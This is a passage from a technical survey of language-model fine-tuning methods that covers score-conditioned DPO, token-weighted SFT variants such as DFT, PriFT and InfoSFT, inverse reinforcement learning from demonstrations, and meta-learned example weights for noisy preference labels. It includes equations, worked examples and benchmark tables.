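The DPO loss stays the same, and at use the prompt asks for a 10.

Plain DPO would push B's probability down throughout training, although B is nearly as good as A. Here the second row pushes it back up. At the start of training both rows have a weight of $\beta/2$, so if the model ignored the requested score, the two pushes would cancel. The model can lower the loss only by learning how an 8 differs from a 9. The labels also prevent plain DPO's opposite mistake of treating C as a good response because it beat D. However, as in plain DPO, the loss doesn't use the size of the score gap, and the scores affect training only as text in the prompt.

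Zhang and colleagues trained five models on UltraFeedback with GPT-4's scores. The last model in the table had already gone through preference training on the same dataset.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: start / DPO / augmented | Arena-Hard: start / DPO / augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19.7 / 18.8 / 26.0 | 17.0 / 17.6 / 18.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20.9 / 21.5 / 31.2 | 24.3 / 21.9 / 30.1 |
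| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 / 28.7 / 31.2 | 26.9 / 33.0 / 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.2 / 50.7 / 59.3 | 42.8 / 35.8 / 43.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, preference-trained | 55.6 / 52.8 / 61.0 | 47.6 / 40.4 / 49.0 |

Training on the augmented data beat plain DPO every time, by 2.5 to 9.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. But plain DPO was a weak baseline here and left several models worse than before. On Arena-Hard, the Gemma models trained on the augmented data finished only slightly above their starting points. Average accuracy on six academic benchmarks changed by less than a point relative to DPO, with four models improving and Mistral getting slightly worse.

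Augmentation doubles the number of pairs, so the gain might come from more training data. To test this, Zhang and colleagues augmented only half of the prompts and discarded the rest, which gave the same number of pairs as plain DPO. Further tests on Qwen2 7B changed other parts of the method:

| Training of Qwen2 7B | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 21.5 |
| Plain DPO, with a request for a 10 at use | 24.4 |
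| Augmented, half of the prompts | 29.6 |
| Augmented, all prompts | 31.2 |
| Augmented, without requests based on high-scoring rejected responses | 29.4 |
| Augmented, without requests based on low-scoring rejected responses | 31.8 |
| Augmented, with the DPO model's implicit rewards as scores | 32.6 |

The extra pairs explain little of the gain on Qwen. They may matter more on Gemma, where the half-sized version reached 53.1%, compared with 50.7% for DPO and 59.3% for the full version.

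It is less clear that the method works by protecting good rejected responses. It does protect them to some extent, since on held-out data DPO sharply lowered the log-probability of rejected responses with scores of 5 or more, while the augmented version lowered it only slightly. But removing the requests based on high-scoring rejected responses reduced the gain of almost 10 points by just 1.8. In a separate experiment with Llama 3 8B, Zhang and colleagues added the chosen response's score to each prompt and left out the reversed pairs. With a strong reward model, this alone raised the win rate from 42.3% to 48.7%. With a much weaker one, it raised the win rate from 41.8% to 44.7%, and adding the reversed pairs brought it to 48.2%. The reversed pairs therefore seem most useful when the labels are unreliable, while much of the benefit comes from telling the model how good the chosen response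 is.

The gain doesn't seem to depend on GPT-4's scores either. In the last row of the table, the scores came from a DPO model trained on the same pairs, and they worked at least as well as GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, though slightly less well on Arena-Hard.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with losses that use scores directly. With a Zephyr SFT model as the starting point, their method reached 16.7% and the best version of InfoNCA reached 14.8%. On Qwen, their method had a much larger lead over RPO, 31.2% to 20.3%, but their RPO run scored below the model it started from, which suggests poor tuning.

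### Asking for a score that is rare in the data

After training with these methods, the model is prompted for the best possible response, which may be the kind it has seen least often. The augmented Qwen model's win rate rose with the requested score, from 25.6% for a 6 to 28.7% for an 8 and 31.2% for a 10. This shows that requesting a higher score produces better responses, but not that a response to a request for a 10 would earn a 10. The scores in UltraFeedback also go up to 10, so the test covers a rare score rather than one higher than any in the data.

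Zhang and colleagues proved that a version of their method with an added SFT term approaches the best policy as the number of pairs $N$ grows, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. The error bound also grows with a coefficient that measures how poorly the data covers the best policy's responses, so the guarantee is weakest when top-scoring responses are scarce. The bound also contains a factor of $(1+e^B)^2$, where $B$ is the range of the new reward. With scores from 1 to 10, $B$ can reach 81, which makes the bound too large to be informative unless the rewards are rescaled.

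Pan and colleagues proved that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a good response that never appears in the data. This holds only if training adjusts each response separately, whereas a real model may learn what distinguishes a response scored 9 from one scored 8 and extend the pattern to responses that would score 10. Any success beyond the data depends on that generalisation, which the training pairs don't test.

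With SFT alone, the model may not even follow requests for common scores. *HelpSteer2* notes that the original SteerLM doesn't explicitly make responses match the requested attributes. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses to each request and trains the model toward the distribution given by the formula for $P(y\mid x,s)$. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted far from the SFT model and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning text that was improbable as ordinary language. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) reports that reward-weighted regression always converges to an optimal policy, while training on requests may not.

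Quark avoids rare labels by using ranks instead of fixed scores, so the top token always covers a fifth of the data. After each round of training, the model writes new responses with the top token in front of the prompt, and Quark adds them to the pool and sorts it again. As the responses improve, the same token represents a higher reward, and the model never has to produce a score for which it has no examples.

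## Rewards hidden in demonstrations

When a dataset has one good answer per prompt and no scores, a developer has no basis for selecting or weighting the answers. But a demonstration carries some information about rewards, because its author chose that answer over others. Some researchers look for this information in the SFT loss, which they treat as reinforcement learning with a badly designed reward. Others use the demonstrations to build a separate reward.

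### The reward inside the SFT loss

REINFORCE trains on responses sampled from the policy, and its average update, without a baseline, is called the policy gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

SFT samples nothing. Write $g(y)$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the change that raises the log-probability of response $y$. SFT's update for a demonstration $y^*$ is then $g(y^*)$. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, put this update into the same form. They write it as a sum over all possible responses in which only the demonstration counts, then multiply and divide each term by the policy's probability:

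$$g(y^*) = \sum_y c(y)\,g(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{c(y)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,g(y)$$

Here $c(y)$ is 1 if $y$ is the demonstration and 0 otherwise. The last sum is an average over responses sampled from the policy, so SFT is a policy gradient whose reward is $c(y)$ divided by the policy's probability of writing $y$. If the policy would write the demonstration once in a million attempts, the reward for writing it is a million.

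Wu and colleagues blame this division for unstable training and for SFT's tendency to generalise less well than reinforcement learning. The instability argument is doubtful. SFT trains on the demonstration directly instead of sampling it from the policy, so the huge reward and the tiny probability of sampling the demonstration cancel exactly. The resulting gradient on a demonstrated token's raw score, or logit, is one minus the token's probability and can't exceed 1. But the identity does highlight that SFT puts the most weight on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

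Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the division by multiplying the loss by the same probability. The probability of a whole response is too small to be a useful weight, so DFT works token by token. With $p_t$ for the policy's probability of the demonstrated token at position $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t\Big]$$

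where $\text{sg}$ tells the optimiser to treat the weight as a constant. Since $p_t\nabla\log p_t = \nabla p_t$, DFT follows the gradient of the sum of the token probabilities, while SFT follows that of the sum of their logarithms.

Suppose a demonstration contains one token with a probability of 0.01 and another with a probability of 0.9. SFT pushes their logits up by 0.99 and 0.10, so the less likely token gets about ten times the push. DFT multiplies each push by the token's probability, which gives 0.0099 and 0.09, so the more likely token now gets about nine times the push.

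Weighting individual tokens instead of whole responses weakens the link with reinforcement learning, because each token still follows the demonstration's earlier tokens rather than the policy's own. It is also essential in practice. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole responses by their probability, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model averaged 15.8% on five maths benchmarks, about the same as before training. With token weights, it averaged 31.6%.

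### How large is the improvement?

The main DFT experiments used 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of competition and school maths problems. DFT beat SFT on all five models. The average score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with SFT and to 37.2% with DFT. The average score of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rose from 1.2% to 3.2% with SFT and to 4.7% with DFT. DFT also did better on visual maths problems and on most coding tests.

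In another experiment, the smaller Qwen model wrote four solutions per problem, and a program kept the correct ones as training data. Plain SFT on these solutions, which is essentially RAFT, averaged 24.0%, while DFT on the same solutions averaged 35.4%. DPO averaged 23.2%, and GRPO reached 32.0% with fresh samples.

Some of the difference comes from how Wu and colleagues sampled answers. They used a temperature of 1, which draws each token at the model's own probabilities, so a model that spreads its probability widely often picks a bad token. In *InfoSFT*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same amount of NuminaMath data but had it always choose the most likely token. SFT then scored 61.6% and DFT 59.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 43.8% and 64.9% in the original experiment. Sampling noise affects DFT less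 because DFT makes the model almost deterministic. DFT still led on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, by 65.4% to 53.4%, but trailed SFT on Llama 3.1 8B, by 15.5% to 24.0%.

Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) also found a smaller advantage in *GFT*, where DFT beat SFT by an average of about three points across six maths benchmarks for both Qwen2.5-Math models. DFT probably helps these models with maths, but by less than the first results suggest.

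### Weights that reinforce themselves

DFT weights each token by its current probability under the model being trained, so a token that gains probability also gains weight. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, measured the effect of this while training Llama 2 7B on 10,000 medical exam questions. They sorted the tokens of 64 held-out answers by their probability before training. The probabilities of tokens that started high soon approached 1, while those of the lowest fifth fell towards zero.

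Anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) restrains this drift with a penalty. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, add a KL term to the DFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

With the reference model first in the KL, the penalty is large when the policy assigns little probability to tokens to which the reference model assigns high probability. Zhu and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.05$. After training on 10,000 examples, ASFT averaged 42.0% on medical questions. DFT averaged 29.2%, which was below the untrained model's 31.4%. Adding the same penalty to ordinary SFT lowered its score from 33.4% to 31.0%, so the benefit comes from combining the penalty with DFT.

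The anchor mattered less on maths. With Qwen2.5 7B, ASFT led DFT by one point at 10,000 examples, trailed by half a point at 30,000 and led by 4.5 points at 100,000. In Gan and colleagues' experiments, ASFT was better than DFT on the larger Qwen2.5-Math model but worse than plain SFT on the smaller one.

PriFT removes the feedback loop by computing the weights once, from a frozen copy of the model before fine-tuning. The simpler version, PriFT-prob, weights each demonstrated token by its probability under the frozen model. It starts out identical to DFT, but its weights never change. A second version, PriFT-mass, adds up the probabilities of the demonstrated token and every other token that is no more likely, then keeps the demonstrated token if the total is at least 0.5 and drops it otherwise. For example, if the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.3, another token has 0.4, and less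 likely tokens share the remaining 0.3, the total is 0.6 and the demonstrated token is kept. If the most likely token had 0.6 instead, the less likely tokens would share only 0.1, so the total would be 0.4 and the demonstrated token would be dropped.

The next table shows results after training on NuminaMath. Each cell gives the average accuracy over 16 attempts, followed by the share of problems that at least one attempt solved, both averaged over five benchmarks.

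| Training | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 / 64.1 | 29.9 / 66.4 |
| SFT | 23.5 / 55.5 | 23.2 / 55.0 |
| DFT | 35.9 / 53.9 | 36.4 / 57.4 |
| ASFT | 35.9 / 60.9 | 35.0 / 62.3 |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7 / 68.6 | 36.7 / 63.8 |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7 / 69.6 | 39.2 / 65.6 |

DFT and PriFT-prob differ only in where the weights come from, so comparing them isolates the effect of the feedback loop. Freezing the weights raised the share of problems solved at least once by 14.8 points on one model and 6.4 on the other. Even so, no fine-tuned version of Qwen3 8B solved as many problems in 16 attempts as the model did before fine-tuning. On that model, the methods mainly made correct answers more frequent, without enabling it to solve new problems.

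Variety also affects later training. After further reinforcement learning, the Qwen3 model that started from DFT averaged 39.6%, compared with 42.7% for the one that started from SFT and 47.7% for the one that started from PriFT-mass.

Frozen weights aren't enough by themselves. Performance dropped substantially when Wang and colleagues took the weights from a model already fine-tuned on 2,000 examples. PriFT requires one extra pass of the frozen model over the data, which adds about 17% to the computation for two epochs of training.

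### When the surprising token is the lesson

All of these methods give little weight to tokens that the model finds unlikely. Such a token may be an error or an arbitrary choice of words, but it may also be what the demonstration was meant to teach. In a control from the PriFT experiments on medical questions, training only on the less probable half of the tokens gave an average of 35.7%, almost the same as PriFT-prob's 35.8% and better than SFT's 33.4%. Training only on the more probable half gave 30.6%, slightly worse than no training.

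InfoSFT looks for a compromise by asking how far a single demonstration should move the model. Let $q$ be the model's probability for the demonstrated token and $p$ the probability that an expert would write it. SFT always pushes towards 1, but most problems have several good solutions, so the expert might write this token only 60% of the time. A KL-regularised update that gives the token a reward of $u$, measured in units of $\beta$, changes its probability to

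$$\frac{q\,e^u}{q\,e^u + 1 - q}$$

Sabbaghi and colleagues proved that the best $u$ makes this equal to $p$. "Best" here means that the updated model is as close as possible to the expert's whole distribution, measured by KL divergence. Solving for $u$ gives $\text{logit}(p) - \text{logit}(q)$, where $\text{logit}(t) = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$. A reward in the policy-gradient view becomes a weight on the SFT loss when multiplied by $q$. Since nobody knows $p$ for each token, InfoSFT replaces it with a constant, 0.93, and sets negative weights to zero:

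$$w(q) = q\,\max\big(0,\ \text{logit}(0.93) - \text{logit}(q)\big)$$

The table shows the push on the token's logit under each method. InfoSFT's overall scale is arbitrary, so only the ratios within its column matter.

| Probability of the token | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0 |

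InfoSFT again pushes the 0.01 token twice as hard as the 0.9 token, but it concentrates on tokens with intermediate probabilities. Its proof of an advantage over SFT and DFT doesn't fully cover this weighting, because the proof assumes that the model gives each demonstrated token a probability below about 0.13, while the largest weights go to tokens near 0.57.

InfoSFT did better than SFT and DFT on maths with all three models tested. It scored 66.2% on MATH500 with the smaller Qwen model, 69.7% with the larger one and 27.8% with Llama 3.1 8B. On code, it performed about as well as DFT with the Qwen models. Sabbaghi and colleagues also trained models to answer chemistry questions and use software tools, and InfoSFT gave the best balance between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

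InfoSFT did worse than SFT when the demonstrations were very unfamiliar. DeepSeek-R1's solutions contain long reasoning between special markers, a format that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct almost never produces. After two epochs of training on such solutions, SFT scored 52.4% on AMC competition problems, InfoSFT 47.5% and DFT 38.1%. One epoch of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT scored highest on the harder AIME problems, with 20.8% against 20.0% for SFT alone, but AIME has only 30 problems. Wu and colleagues, however, found that DFT beat SFT by nine points when they trained the small Qwen2.5-Math model on similar data. Their usual limit of 4,096 tokens per answer may have cut off long reasoning, whereas Sabbaghi and colleagues allowed about 16,000.

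In *What Should SFT Learn?*, Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to identify which surprising tokens are useful to learn by measuring how much the prompt helps to predict each token. They compute the token's probability with and without the prompt, leaving the preceding answer tokens unchanged. If the prompt raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.1, it halves the token's surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), and the token scores 0.5. A comma with a probability of 0.9 either way scores 0. The final weight increases with both this score and the policy's current probability for the token, so very unlikely tokens still start with little weight. The authors report consistent gains over SFT and earlier weighting methods, again on maths and code.

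### Less weight for problems the model can solve

When a program can check the answer, letting the model try the problem shows more directly than a token's probability whether the model needs a demonstration. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (OSW-FT; Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) has the model attempt each problem twice, then weights the SFT loss on the expert's solution by one minus the success rate. The weight is 1 if both attempts fail, 0.5 if one succeeds and 0 if both do. OSW-FT never trains on the model's attempts.

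The weight resembles the advantage in reinforcement learning, which is a response's reward minus the average reward. The expert's solution earns a reward of 1 and the model's average reward is its success rate, so the advantage is 1 minus the success rate. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance motivates the weight but is not an exact equivalence, since the solution comes from the dataset rather than the model.

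The experiments used three Qwen3 base models, trained on 10,000 multiple-choice maths questions. On MATH-500, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.0% with OSW-FT and 76.4% with SFT, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 57.4% and 52.2%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had scored 56.4% before training, so its gain over SFT came mostly from avoiding the drop that SFT caused. OSW-FT made no difference for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. GRPO, with eight samples per problem, did better than OSW-FT on the two smaller models and worse on the largest.

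The only test outside maths was GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which the largest model improved from 27.3% to 32.3%. Random weights with the same average did worse than success-based weights on the smallest model, so the method does more than lower the learning rate. But a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question counts as a success, which lowers the weight on a solution the model may still need to learn from.

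### Results on maths and on other tasks

In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (September 2026) compared several of these methods on maths and code. They trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. On maths, DFT beat SFT by 14 to 17 points on three Qwen models and was the best of the four token-weighting methods they tested. On code, DFT scored lower than SFT on two of the three models. The table shows these results beside those of the other groups, with scores in per cent.

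| Task | Model | Before | SFT | DFT | Experiment by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen3 4B | 22.0 | 20.0 | 34.7 | Li and colleagues |
| Code | Qwen3 4B | 39.7 | 45.7 | 40.0 | Li and colleagues |
| Code | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 26.4 | 30.2 | 32.8 | Li and colleagues |
| Code | Qwen3 4B Instruct | 51.8 | 43.9 | 42.2 | Wang and colleagues |
| Code (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.2 | 54.9 | 67.7 | Wu and colleagues |
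| Medicine, 10,000 examples | Llama 2 7B | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Medicine, 100,000 examples | Llama 2 7B | 31.4 | 35.7 | 38.1 | Zhu and colleagues |

DFT's large, repeated gains are all in maths, mostly with Qwen models that had already been trained on a lot of it. Wu and colleagues also tested factual recall on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Their conclusion that DFT suits tasks the model is already fairly good at, while SFT is better for teaching new facts, fits most of the evidence.

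Li and colleagues also note that multiplying the SFT loss by a weight of zero or more can shrink or enlarge the push towards a demonstrated token, but can't turn it into a push away. Their alternative, SCALE, completes ordinary SFT first, then freezes the result and learns how strongly to apply the change SFT made at each token and in each part of the network. A strength of 0 cancels the change, a negative strength reverses it, and a strength above 1 exaggerates it. SCALE learns these strengths solely by trying to reduce the model's own uncertainty, so it depends on confidence being a good guide to correctness.

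SCALE beat DFT on maths by 1.9 to 6.1 points. However, Li and colleagues tried 42 ranges of allowed strengths and reported the one that scored best on the test benchmarks, which exaggerates SCALE's lead.

### Learning an explicit reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) apply it to demonstrations with two nested problems. The inner problem finds the best policy $\pi_r$ for a given reward $r$ under the usual KL penalty. The outer problem chooses the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most likely:

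$$\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \log\pi_r(y\mid x) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ depends on the reward too. Its gradient turns out to be an average over the policy's own responses $\tilde y$, so the update for a reward model with parameters $\varphi$ is

$$\frac1\beta\Big(\nabla_\varphi r_\varphi(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\varphi r_\varphi(x,\tilde y)\big]\Big)$$

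One training step raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of the policy's current response. The next step adjusts the policy to the new reward, and the two steps alternate. The method compares two responses much as a reward model does, but nobody has to label the pair.

Inverse reinforcement learning can give a different result from SFT. Suppose a reference model gives three possible responses equal probability, and the only demonstration is the third. SFT moves all the probability to that response. If the reward must lie between 0 and $R$, inverse reinforcement learning gives the demonstrated response a probability of $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$ and each of the others $1/(2+e^{R/\beta})$. With $R/\beta = 2$, these are 0.79 and 0.11, so the other two responses keep some of their original probability.

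The difference comes entirely from restricting the reward. Every policy that the reference model allows is optimal for its own implicit reward, so with no restriction on $r$, the outer problem is the SFT objective in another form. Learning a reward can help only if the reward model is restricted in a useful way, for example because good judgments follow simpler rules than good writing, as Swamy and colleagues argued for preference data.

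Li and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, training only on the preferred responses. On held-out pairs, the SFT model gave higher probability to the rejected response on average, while the models trained with a learned reward gave higher probability to the preferred one. This is indirect evidence, because a response's probability also depends on its length. On a standard set of academic benchmarks, the average score rose from 59.5% to 61.0%.

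### Training against the model's own answers

Their second algorithm does without a separate reward model by using the policy's implicit reward. The update becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big]$$

If the responses $\tilde y$ come from the current policy, the second term averages to zero, leaving plain SFT. The method differs from SFT only because it reuses responses from an earlier version of the policy for several updates.

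Li and colleagues note that this is closely related to self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which others introduced the same year. In each round of SPIN, the latest model $\pi_k$ answers the training prompts. SPIN then applies the usual DPO loss, with the demonstration $y$ as the chosen response, the model's answer $\tilde y$ as the rejected one, and $\pi_k$ as the reference model.

SPIN turns demonstrations into preference pairs by generating only one answer per prompt. Pan and colleagues' result on what DPO learns implies that the exact minimum of the loss at $\beta = 1$ is the distribution of the demonstrations, which is also SFT's target. At smaller $\beta$, the minimum overshoots this target and favours responses that are much more typical of the demonstrations than of the model. Once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the demonstrations, the loss no longer favours any change to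 the model.

SPIN also assumes that the demonstration is always the better response. As the model improves, some of its answers may be as good or better, but SPIN still trains the model against them.

### Partial credit for similar answers

SFT's hidden reward is zero even for a perfect paraphrase of the demonstration. Gan and colleagues propose GFT, which scores eight responses to each maths problem: one demonstration, three solutions from a larger model and four from the model being trained. It weights each response in proportion to how far its score is above or below the group's average. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math model scored 70.5% on competition maths when trained with GFT, compared with 66.0% with GRPO and 64.4% with DFT. GFT needs a rule that can grade the answers, and open-ended writing has no such rule.

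*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) grades each response by comparing it with the demonstration, a human-approved answer to the same prompt. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and an embedding model converts each response and the demonstration into vectors that represent their meaning. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. Online reinforcement learning then trains the model on these rewards. RLSR defines its reward from the demonstrations rather than learning one, and it has to generate responses throughout training.

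For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the AlpacaEval win rate was 21.0% after SFT, 26.3% after RLSR and 30.7% after SFT followed by RLSR. Results on narrower tests were mixed. After training on another dataset, the same model scored 20.0% on competition maths with SFT and 24.3% with RLSR, both below its original 25.0%. On the HumanEval coding test, SFT raised the score from 56.7% to 65.2%, while RLSR left it unchanged with a small embedding model and raised it to 62.8% with a large one. Similarity of meaning is a crude standard for such tasks, since a program with one wrong character can have almost the same embedding as a correct one. The comparison may favour RLSR, because its developers tuned its learning rate for each model family but used one rate for all SFT runs.

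## Meta-level signals: learned example weights and rewards for judging

The example weights described so far come from fixed formulas, which can't correct a wrong score or label. Some newer methods learn the weights during training by checking whether each example helps with a second objective. Others train a model to judge responses better so it can produce better labels for its own training.

### Looking one step ahead

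Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight. Two-level, or bilevel, optimisation puts one training problem inside another:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

The inner problem is to train the policy on the weighted examples. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the trained policy achieves a low $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$, which might be the DPO loss on a few hundred carefully checked pairs.

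Solving this exactly would mean training a language model to completion for every set of weights. Practical methods instead take one trial step on the weighted examples and see what it does to the outer loss. With $g_i$ for the gradient of $\ell_i$ and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, the step leads to

$$\theta'(w) = \theta - \alpha\sum_i w_i\,g_i$$

By the chain rule, the outer loss at $\theta'$ changes with each weight at the rate

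$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\,\alpha\; g_{\text{out}}\cdot g_i$$

where $g_{\text{out}}$ is the gradient of the outer loss at $\theta'$. Gradient descent therefore raises an example's weight when its gradient has a positive dot product with the outer gradient, because training on that example also lowers the outer loss.

Suppose the model has only two parameters and the outer gradient is (2, 1). Four examples start with a weight of 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the learning rate for the weights is 1:

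| Example | Gradient | Dot product with (2, 1) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.80 |
| B | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | 0.35 |
| C | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | (4, −2) | 6 | 1.10 |

D gains more than A because its gradient is longer, even though that gradient aligns less closely with the outer gradient. The rule measures how much a step on the example would help, so examples with large gradients gain or lose the most.

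Learned example weights can expose wrong labels. At the start of DPO training, swapping the chosen and rejected responses exactly reverses a pair's gradient. So if training on the pair with the correct label would lower the outer loss, training on it with the wrong label raises that loss, and the pair's weight falls.

Most methods don't store a separate weight for each example. They train a small network to compute the weight from a few features, so that what it learns from one pair carries over to similar ones. The remaining difficulty is the dot product, which seems to need a separate gradient for every example. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, avoid this by moving the parameters slightly in both directions along the outer gradient and comparing the losses:

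$$g_{\text{out}}\cdot g_i \;\approx\; \frac{\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon\,g_{\text{out}}) - \ell_i(\theta-\epsilon\,g_{\text{out}})}{2\epsilon}$$

In the case of example A, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the two moves change the loss by +0.03 and −0.03. The difference, 0.06, divided by 0.02 gives the correct value of 3. This estimate requires two extra forward passes per batch.

### Reducing the influence of wrong labels

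*Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) cites studies in which 20 to 40% of preference pairs were noisy, and in which adding ten percentage points of noise lowered a model's win rate by up to 30 points.

Qu and colleagues worked out what ideal weights would do about this. Let $p$ be the true probability that response A is preferred to response B, and $q$ the probability that the noisy data says so. If labels for A have weight $w_A$ and labels for B have weight $w_B$, the implicit reward gap that minimises the weighted DPO loss is

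$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{w_A}{w_B}$$

Clean data would give $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the right weights recover this value from noisy labels. If $p$ is 0.9 and 30% of labels are flipped, $q$ is 0.66, and labels for A need 4.6 times the weight of labels for B. Qu and colleagues proved that bilevel optimisation finds such weights under ideal conditions, including an outer objective with clean labels. In practice, nobody knows $p$ or $q$ for each pair, so a weighting network has to rely on indirect clues.

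*Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) uses three clues: how much more probable one response is than the other under the model, the pair's current DPO loss, and the model's uncertainty about the next token. A small clean dataset provides the outer loss. With 30% of the training labels wrong, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model ranked 97.1% of test pairs correctly. It reached 95.8% with the first clue alone, so the other two added little, although the paper calls combining all three essential.

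*Learning Temporally-Aware Sample Weights for Preference Optimization* (Li, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) describes MetaPO, which uses each preference pair's training history to set its weight. A pair whose implicit reward gap has swung back and forth is more likely to be mislabelled or ambiguous than a pair with the same current gap that has been steady. MetaPO tracks the gap, its volatility and the policy's distance from the reference model, using a current value and a running average of each. A formula with seven trainable parameters turns these six numbers into a weight. Every 100 steps, MetaPO updates the formula to improve results on a validation set made up of 3% of the training data.

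On Llama 3 8B, MetaPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.2% for DPO and 54.7% for FocalPO, which computes weights from the current gap with a fixed formula. On Arena-Hard, MetaPO scored 36.2%, DPO 33.1% and FocalPO 34.6%. Each pair's history seems to matter, because removing it lowered MetaPO's raw AlpacaEval win rate from 51.6% to 48.1%, below FocalPO's 49.8%. The size of this effect is hard to explain. As written, the algorithm updates a pair's record only when the pair comes up in training, and training lasted three epochs, so a pair's volatility would be based on at most three measurements.

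Both methods need at least fairly reliable labels for the outer step, but PACMR-DPO, from Qu and colleagues, does not. It translates each prompt from English to Chinese and back, leaving the two responses unchanged. Since the meaning should be the same, the policy should still prefer the same response. The outer loss treats the policy's preference on the original prompt as the correct label for the translated one, provided the policy is at least 60% confident. The weighting network's inputs are the sum and difference of the two implicit rewards.

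They tested this on Llama 2 7B after flipping 20, 30 or 40% of the labels at random. GPT-5.1 compared each model's responses with those of ordinary DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won, and the average weight PACMR-DPO gave to correct and flipped pairs. Dr. DPO is a robust version of DPO with a fixed weighting rule. The "clean labels" column gives results for the same weighting network trained with clean pairs in the outer step.

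| Task and share flipped | Dr. DPO | PACMR-DPO | Clean labels | Weights, correct / flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 55.4 | 61.6 | 52.8 | 0.72 / 0.33 |
| Summaries, 30% | 60.9 | 61.1 | 61.9 | 0.69 / 0.39 |
| Summaries, 40% | 49.6 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 0.56 / 0.41 |
| Dialogue, 20% | 60.5 | 65.1 | 58.9 | 0.54 / 0.39 |
| Dialogue, 30% | 60.6 | 74.0 | 73.4 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Dialogue, 40% | 39.9 | 40.6 | 39.0 | 0.52 / 0.50 |

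Many comparisons were ties, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement. In the last row, PACMR-DPO lost only about 17% of the time. But the weights in that row barely differ between correct and flipped pairs, so noise detection can't explain much of that result.

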